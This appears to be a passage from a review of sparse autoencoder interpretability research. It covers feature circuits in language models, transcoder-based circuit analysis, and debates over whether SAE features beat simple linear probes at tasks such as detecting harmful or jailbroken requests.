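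Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with neurons is less clear-cut, because each error is a vector while a neuron is one number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes that circuits made of neurons are unwieldy. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream errors from their circuits, performance dropped severely, even though the SAEs left only 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm but, as with the loss increases in Gemma and Llama, that doesn't necessarily mean those SAEs are better.

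The circuit that Marks and colleagues explained in detail handles sentence openings like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others carry this information past the end of the relative clause, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. To keep the circuit readable, they limited it to 86 features and error terms, which preserved only 21% of the performance. The explanation is plausible but leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

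They also tested whether human judgements about features predict the effect of removing them. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then examined the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession, many of them related to gender. The table gives the results on balanced data, in percent. Ideally, the accuracy for gender is 50%. The last column gives the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst.

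| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The descriptions were good enough to guide a useful intervention. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task doesn't show that an SAE is necessary. It also doesn't show that the classifier treats each of the 55 features as a separate unit, because the intervention removed them together.

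Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, use attention-output SAEs for GPT-2 Small and replace the MLPs with transcoders, which avoids estimating effects with gradients through the MLPs. When the attention patterns and normalisation scales are frozen, the contributions of the token embeddings, positions and SAE errors add up exactly, apart from constants, to the value of the feature being explained.

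One example is an attention feature in layer 1 that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an earlier feature for opening brackets contributes 104% of the attention feature's value at a "1" and 314% at the "3". These figures exceed 100% because other features, mainly one for closing brackets, reduce the value. On average, 84% of the positive contribution passes through a single head. This breakdown explains in much more detail how the model could keep track of brackets than a description of the texts in which the feature is active.

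However, the features at both ends of each connection are learned approximations, so the graph shows how SAE and transcoder features connect, and only indirectly how the model's own parts do. Ge and colleagues also remove all SAE errors before searching for a circuit. Their attention SAEs leave 8% to 31% of the variance unexplained, and the circuits can't show what that part contributes. Keeping the errors would make their share directly measurable, because the contributions are additive.

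### Are the features useful?

Because it is hard to establish what a model uses, some researchers have instead asked whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned in 2025 that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as recognising deception, they should already make something new possible. They tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that had not appeared in the training data.

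A linear classifier on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear classifier on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new data than one on the original activation, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

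Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 classification tasks. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that better reconstruction may not mean better results on such tasks.

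After these and other negative results, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and said that the field had probably invested too much in it. The team did not call SAEs useless, and the company released Gemma Scope 2 later the same year. The results are good evidence against using SAEs where a simple classifier would do, but weaker evidence about whether the model uses the features. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the lack of an SAE feature for it could be correct.

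Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. To train a classifier for harmful requests, you must already know what to look for and have labelled examples. An SAE instead produces a list of candidate concepts, which can help someone who wants to know what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind when they used SAE features to discover that harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws in data.

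How much we need to know about a feature depends on what we are studying. To study which headlines get clicks, it's enough that people can describe a feature and that it predicts clicks, whether or not the language model uses it. To explain how the model does addition, the features have to correspond to something in its computation, so a list of interpretable features is only a starting point. In their work on attention outputs, Kissane and colleagues used features to form a hypothesis about the role of "and" in indirect object identification, then tested it without the SAE.
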